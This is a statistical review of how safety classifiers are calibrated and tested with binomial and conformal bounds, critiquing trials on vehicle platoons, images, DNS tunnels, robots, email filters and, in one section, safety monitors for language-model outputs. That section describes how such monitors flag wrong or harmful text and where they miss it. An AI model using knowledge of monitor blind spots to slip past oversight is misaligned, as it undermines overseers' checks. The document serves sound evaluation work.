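The guarantee depends on conditions that a team can't verify from its calibration set alone. Before relying on the offset, the team should count the classifier's errors on labelled inputs that weren't used for training or calibration. Most of the published trials ran some form of this test, but several measured something other than the rate their theorem limits.

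### A test on fresh inputs

For a joint target ε, the test has four steps.

1. Freeze the classifier and the offset.
2. Draw N new inputs at random from the stream the classifier will receive. Experts label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
3. Count the unsafe inputs that the classifier accepts. Call this number k.
4. Compute 1 − B(k − 1; N, ε), the probability of k or more unsafe acceptances if the true joint rate were exactly ε. If it is below a level chosen beforehand, such as 5%, conclude that the offset breaks the target.

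Step 4 is an exact one-sided binomial test. To test a miss rate, the team uses the number of unsafe test inputs as N and α as the target. For the unsafe share, N is the number of accepted test inputs.

Suppose the team in the running example, which calibrated with r = 5 for a joint target of 1%, tests its offset on another 1,000 inputs. If the true joint rate were 1%, the chance of 16 or more unsafe acceptances would be 4.8%, and the chance of 15 or more would be 8.2%. At the 5% significance level, the team therefore rejects the offset if it counts at least 16 unsafe acceptances.

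A count below 16 doesn't show that the offset is good. If the true joint rate is 2%, the count reaches 16 or more 85% of the time, but at 1.5% it does so only 43% of the time. To be 95% confident from the test set alone that the rate is at most 1%, the team needs a count of four or fewer. An offset with a true rate of 0.5%, the average for this rule, produces a count that low only 44% of the time. With 5,000 test inputs, it would meet the equivalent requirement about 99% of the time.

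The team can also check whether the test count agrees with the calibration. Imagine merging the unsafe inputs from both sets into one list, sorted by boundary offset. The classifier accepts at least k unsafe test inputs exactly when no more than r − 1 of the top k + r − 1 inputs on this list come from the calibration set. If both sets come from the same population, each input on the list has probability n ÷ (n + N) of being a calibration input. The chance of k or more unsafe acceptances is then very nearly

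B(r − 1; k + r − 1, n ÷ (n + N))

With n = N = 1,000 and r = 5, the two calculations give:

| Unsafe test inputs accepted | Chance of at least this many if the true joint rate is 1% | Chance if both sets come from the same population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 9.0% |
| 14 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.08% |

A count of 14 isn't enough to conclude that the true rate is above 1%. But a count that high would be surprising if the two sets came from the same population and the code were correct, so the team should look for a leak, a change in the inputs or a programming error before deploying the classifier. The team should make the same checks if the count is far below the prediction.

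### Repeated random splits

Testing one offset on one test set doesn't show how often the calibration procedure fails, which is what δ describes. To estimate that failure rate, a team can pool its labelled inputs and split them at random into a calibration half and a test half many times. For each split, it chooses an offset using the calibration half and measures the error rate on the test half. The estimate is the share of splits in which that error rate exceeds the target.

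This share differs from the failure chance because each test half adds its own sampling noise. With 1,000 inputs in each half and r = 5, the test rate exceeds 1% when the classifier accepts 11 or more unsafe test inputs. By the formula above, the chance of that is 5.9%, about twice the true failure chance of 2.9%, so about six bad splits in a hundred would be normal. Simulations avoid this noise when the true error rate is known, as in the Neyman–Pearson simulation with two Gaussian distributions.

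The 5.9% figure also holds for any classifier and any pool of data, as long as the pool contains enough unsafe inputs with different boundary offsets. Random splitting makes the two halves alike, even if the pool is flawed. Repeated splits can therefore be used to detect a program that sorts the list in the wrong direction, but not a difference between the pool and the inputs the classifier will receive in use. They also hide near-duplicates, which end up in both halves. A team worried about either problem should split by date, site or scenario instead.

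### The vehicle-platoon experiment

Carlevaro and colleagues (2023) tested the binomial rule on simulated convoys of four to nine vehicles. The vehicles travel at 10–90 km/h with gaps of 4–9 metres until the leader brakes. The simulation counts a collision when a gap shrinks to a set minimum, such as 2 metres. The researchers used 3,000 of the 20,000 braking events for training. For calibration, they used 10,320 events for ε = 1%, 2,064 for ε = 5% and 1,032 for ε = 10%, choosing these sizes for a failure chance of one in a million.

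The paper compares support vector machines, support vector data descriptions and logistic regression. Each classifier has nine versions with different training settings, which gives 27 results for each ε. The figures in the results table are described as joint rates on the test set. The rank rule gives r = 52 for all three calibration sizes, so the average joint rate should be r ÷ (n + 1), about half the target.

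| Target ε | Predicted joint rate | Support vector machine | Data description | Logistic regression | Results above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1–4% | 1–2% | 2% | 15 of 27 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4–8% | 5–6% | 0–3% | 7 of 27 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 9–16% | 9–11% | 6–10% | 6 of 27 |

The largest excess relative to the target is at ε = 1%, where one of the support vector machines has an observed rate of 0.04. The size of the test set is uncertain because the paper gives it as the training size minus the calibration size, which must be a misprint, since the result is negative for ε = 1%. If the test set contained all 6,680 events left over from training and calibration, a rate that rounds to 0.04 means at least 234 accepted collisions (3.5%). At a true joint rate of 1%, we would expect about 67, and the chance of 234 or more would be below 10⁻⁵⁵.

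A smaller test set would not change the conclusion much. With 300 test events, a rate of 0.04 would mean at least 11 accepted collisions when we would expect three, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10,000.

An unlucky calibration set can't explain the result either. The formula for comparing calibration and test counts allows for chance in both sets, and it gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷. Testing many classifiers doesn't explain it, since the chance that any of the 81 offsets misses its target is at most 81 in a million.

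The spread of the results is just as strange. Barring ties, each of the 27 classifiers calibrated for a given ε accepts exactly 51 unsafe calibration events. Their joint rates should therefore be similar, and so should their miss rates, because the base rate is the same for all of them. But at ε = 5%, the reported rates range from 0.00 to 0.08.

### What might explain the excess

One possible cause is that the table reports the unsafe share, which does vary with the number of safe events a classifier accepts. This would match the paper's verbal description of the bound as a conditional probability. By the paper's calibration counts, one data description accepted 2,395 safe events at ε = 1%, so its unsafe share is 51 in 2,446, or 2.1%, and the table gives 0.02. Another accepted 463 safe events at ε = 10%, so its unsafe share is 9.9%, and the table gives 0.11.

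The other two classifiers fit less well. A support vector machine that accepted 1,390 safe events at ε = 1% should have an unsafe share of about 3.5%, but the table reports 0.01. The logistic regressions accepted about 5,370 safe events, so their unsafe share should be about 0.9%, but the table reports 0.02 for all of them. If the table does report unsafe shares, the result of 0.04 is not a violation, because that classifier accepted only 8.5% of calibration events and its joint rate would be about 0.3%.

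The test events may also have differed from the calibration events, for example if the split followed the order in which the simulations ran and the settings changed along the way. Overlap between the training and calibration sets would make the offsets too lax. The code may have used a different rank from the one in the theorem, although this alone would not explain why the results vary so much within one ε. The table may also contain mistakes.

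Reporting three counts for each result would settle most of this: test events, accepted events, and accepted events that ended in a collision. A 2025 navigation paper by Toscano-Duran and colleagues, which shares two authors with the platoon paper, still cites the 2023 preprint rather than a later version.

The experiment was well suited to revealing a failure because it had many test events and the simulator recorded whether each one ended in a collision. But the reported rate may not be the joint rate, so the results neither confirm nor refute the guarantee.

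### Six image tasks

The 2024 paper on image classification applies the rule to neural networks in six binary tasks. Three involve pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse: 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 2 and 5. The other three involve distinguishing trucks from cars, Renaissance from Baroque paintings, and chest X-rays with pneumonia from those without. Before calibration, the networks wrongly accepted at most 5% of the class they were meant to reject in every task except trucks and cars, where they accepted 38%.

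Carlevaro and colleagues present most of the results after calibration as plots of how often the true label was missing from the conformal set of plausible labels, for values of ε from 1% to 50%. This error combines mistakes on both classes, and the plots don't show any of the three error rates. The combined error stayed close to ε in five tasks and was far below ε for the X-rays.

The conformal method should produce an error rate close to ε on any random split, so a close match provides little information about the accepted region. For example, the digit networks made few mistakes, and the conformal sets reached the higher error levels by leaving more images with no plausible label.

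The paper's only figure for the calibrated classifier's own errors is that it overlooked "at most 1%" of pneumonia images at ε = 1%. This seems to be a miss rate. If so, the joint rate was also at most 1%, which meets the target. But the paper doesn't give the number of test images or errors, so a reader can't calculate a confidence limit for this figure.

The paper doesn't state δ for this task either, but the X-ray collection has only 5,856 images. Even if all of them were used for calibration, δ would be at least about 4 in 10,000 under the paper's sample-size formula with ε = 1%.

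Trucks and cars would have been the most informative case because that network made by far the most errors before calibration, but the paper doesn't report its false-negative rate after calibration. The image trials show that the method runs on neural networks, but a reader could not detect a moderate failure of the joint bound from the published numbers.

### Hidden network traffic

A DNS tunnel hides other traffic inside the lookups that computers use to turn website names into addresses. In their 2024 conformal paper, Carlevaro and colleagues tried to detect such tunnels in 10,000 examples of network traffic. Each example has 12 features, which are the mean, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape for query size, answer size and the time between queries and answers.

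The authors coded "tunnel" as the target class, which is normally "safe", so the bound limits the joint rate of false alarms. They report that this rate rose more slowly than ε for all three kinds of classifier as ε increased from 5% to 50%.

The paper plots the conformal error separately for each class, which is the closest it comes to measuring missed tunnels. The true label was missing less often for tunnels than for ordinary traffic with support vector machines, but more often with data descriptions, where the gap widened as ε increased. The overall error can therefore be below ε while the error among tunnels is higher, so an operator who fears missed attacks should calibrate on tunnels alone.

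The test could have revealed a large excess of false alarms but could provide little evidence about a small one, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The data come from an internal network and are not public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test with other splits.

### Robots crossing paths

Two navigation trials simulated 20 small robots shuttling between opposite targets, with their paths crossing in the middle. A run was unsafe if any robots collided. Each trial used 10,000 runs and a target of ε = 10%.

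In the 2024 trial, Narteni and colleagues predicted collisions from three settings of the robots' behaviour, including the safety margin each robot keeps. They calibrated a support vector machine on 5,000 runs with r = 250 and δ at one in a million. The miss rate fell from 18% before calibration to 7% with the rank rule and 10% with the conformal method. The share of safe runs the classifier accepted also fell, from 89% to 84% with the rank rule and 85% with the conformal method.

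The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 41% of runs ended in a collision, so the joint rate under the rank rule was about 3%, compared with the expected 250 in 5,001, or 5%. The difference is on the safe side, but chance would not easily explain it if the test set had 2,000 runs or more. The offset may have been stricter than the rule requires, or the test runs may have been easier than the calibration runs.

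In their 2025 trial, Toscano-Duran and colleagues added a second kind of input, based on how evenly the robots were spread out during a run. They report miss rates. We calculated the joint rates and unsafe shares in the table from their accuracy figures, so those values are approximate.

| Inputs and method | Miss rate | Joint rate | Unsafe share | Safe runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, rank rule | 9.9% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 68% |
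| Settings, conformal | 10.1% | 4.6% | 10.9% | 69% |
| Positions, rank rule | 11.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 74% |
| Positions, conformal | 16.9% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 84% |

All four joint rates are well below 10%, and the two for the rank rule are close to the 5% expected when r is half of εn. This is the clearest agreement between theory and measurement in these engineering trials. Three of the four unsafe shares exceed 10%, the paper's stated limit for them, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which bounds only the joint rate. The paper gives percentages rather than counts, so we can't tell whether 10.7% differs from 10% by more than chance.

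Toscano-Duran and colleagues prefer the conformal method for the position data because its accuracy is higher (83.7% against 79.8%). Accuracy is a poor measure here because a missed collision and a rejected safe run lower it equally. The conformal method gained accuracy by accepting more safe runs, but it also missed 16.9% of collisions, compared with 11.9% for the other method.

The position data, which describes the robots' spread over a run, is also available only after the run ends, so this classifier can sort finished simulations but can't warn of a collision in advance.

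### Monitors for language models

A safety monitor can score a language model's text as the model generates it. Schirmer and colleagues studied a monitor that raises an alarm the first time this safety score falls below a threshold. Whether it raises an alarm depends only on the lowest score in the output, so calibration uses only that score from each output, however long the output is.

Their main experiments limit the false alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags. In one, the monitor looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a smaller model, Mistral-7B, solved 26%. A third model scored each step of their reasoning. In two other experiments, the monitor looked for harmful content, in one case in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving.

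Across ten repetitions of the experiments, the high-confidence rule kept the false-alarm rate below the target, even allowing for variation between runs. The average rule also met its weaker guarantee. One competing method exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Its proof assumes that the ratio between two probability distributions is known, but in practice the method has to estimate this ratio, and errors in the estimate may have caused the excess.

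An appendix reverses the problem and limits the miss rate, the share of wrong solutions that never trigger an alarm. Both rules kept this rate at the chosen level on the mathematics problems, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially for Claude.

How many wrong solutions the monitor catches depends on the quality of the score. In a test on Mistral's solutions with false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when a separate model scored the steps, but only about half when it used Mistral's own confidence in its words.

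This design could reveal a rule that fails often, as the competing method's results show, but ten runs are too few to check a small δ. A rule that missed its target on 20% of calibration sets would have an 11% chance of showing no failures in ten independent runs.

### An email filter that limits false alarms

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated email filters to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages. A safety bound usually limits the opposite error, unsafe inputs marked safe, but this guarantee places no limit on how many malicious emails get through.

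The researchers scored emails with three models. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on 26,202 emails, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, without any special training, for the probability that an email was phishing. For each model, they compared a threshold chosen on a validation set with a conformal threshold computed from 2,000 legitimate emails. The test set contained 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. Each pair in the table gives the result for the validation threshold, then the conformal one.

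| Model | Distinct scores | Legitimate emails flagged | Malicious emails missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 0.8% | 6.2% / 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 0.1% | 11.3% / 43.6% |

Conformal calibration cut Claude's false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008. It also lowered recall, the share of malicious emails caught, from 0.938 to 0.875, which doubled the miss rate. GPT-4o's miss rate nearly quadrupled, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject that filter.

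This happens because the scores are coarse, which leaves many emails tied. Two standard methods for recalibrating probabilities made no difference to either commercial model, because they rescale the scores without separating tied emails.

Averaging three GPT-4o answers per email, each sampled with some randomness, increased the number of distinct scores to 105. The filter then caught 73% of malicious emails, up from 56%, and still flagged only 0.5% of legitimate ones. Breaking ties at random raised the share caught to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random number.

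The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of conformal calibration for Claude. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. If the validation threshold had flagged at most 1% of them, the chance of it flagging 4.0% of similar test emails would be less than one in a billion. The threshold likely fell on a tied score, and the filter flagged every email with that score. A simple rule that counted ties correctly would have avoided much of the excess.

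The test set was large enough to reveal a serious failure, since a true false-positive rate of 2% would have flagged about 78 legitimate emails, compared with 39 at 1%. But it doesn't prove that Claude's rate is below 1%, because an observed rate of 0.8%, or about 31 flagged emails, has a 95% upper limit of roughly 1.1%.

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 2,000 calibration emails, the rule can leave up to 19 legitimate ones above the threshold, and for continuous scores the true rate exceeds 1% on about 47% of calibration sets. To keep the true rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, the rule could leave at most 12 above the threshold.

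Bista and colleagues examined this variation by recalibrating BERT on smaller samples from the same 2,000 emails. With 100 emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% and its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so individual samples could easily exceed the target. With 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They report a standard deviation of zero for the full set, but only because there is one way to choose all 2,000 emails.

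They also tested calibrating on emails from a different source than the test emails. BERT calibrated on legitimate emails from the company Enron flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection of messages. GPT-4o calibrated on legitimate SpamAssassin emails flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron emails. When the calibration and test emails came from the same source, the rates were 1.1% for BERT and 0.1% for GPT-4o.
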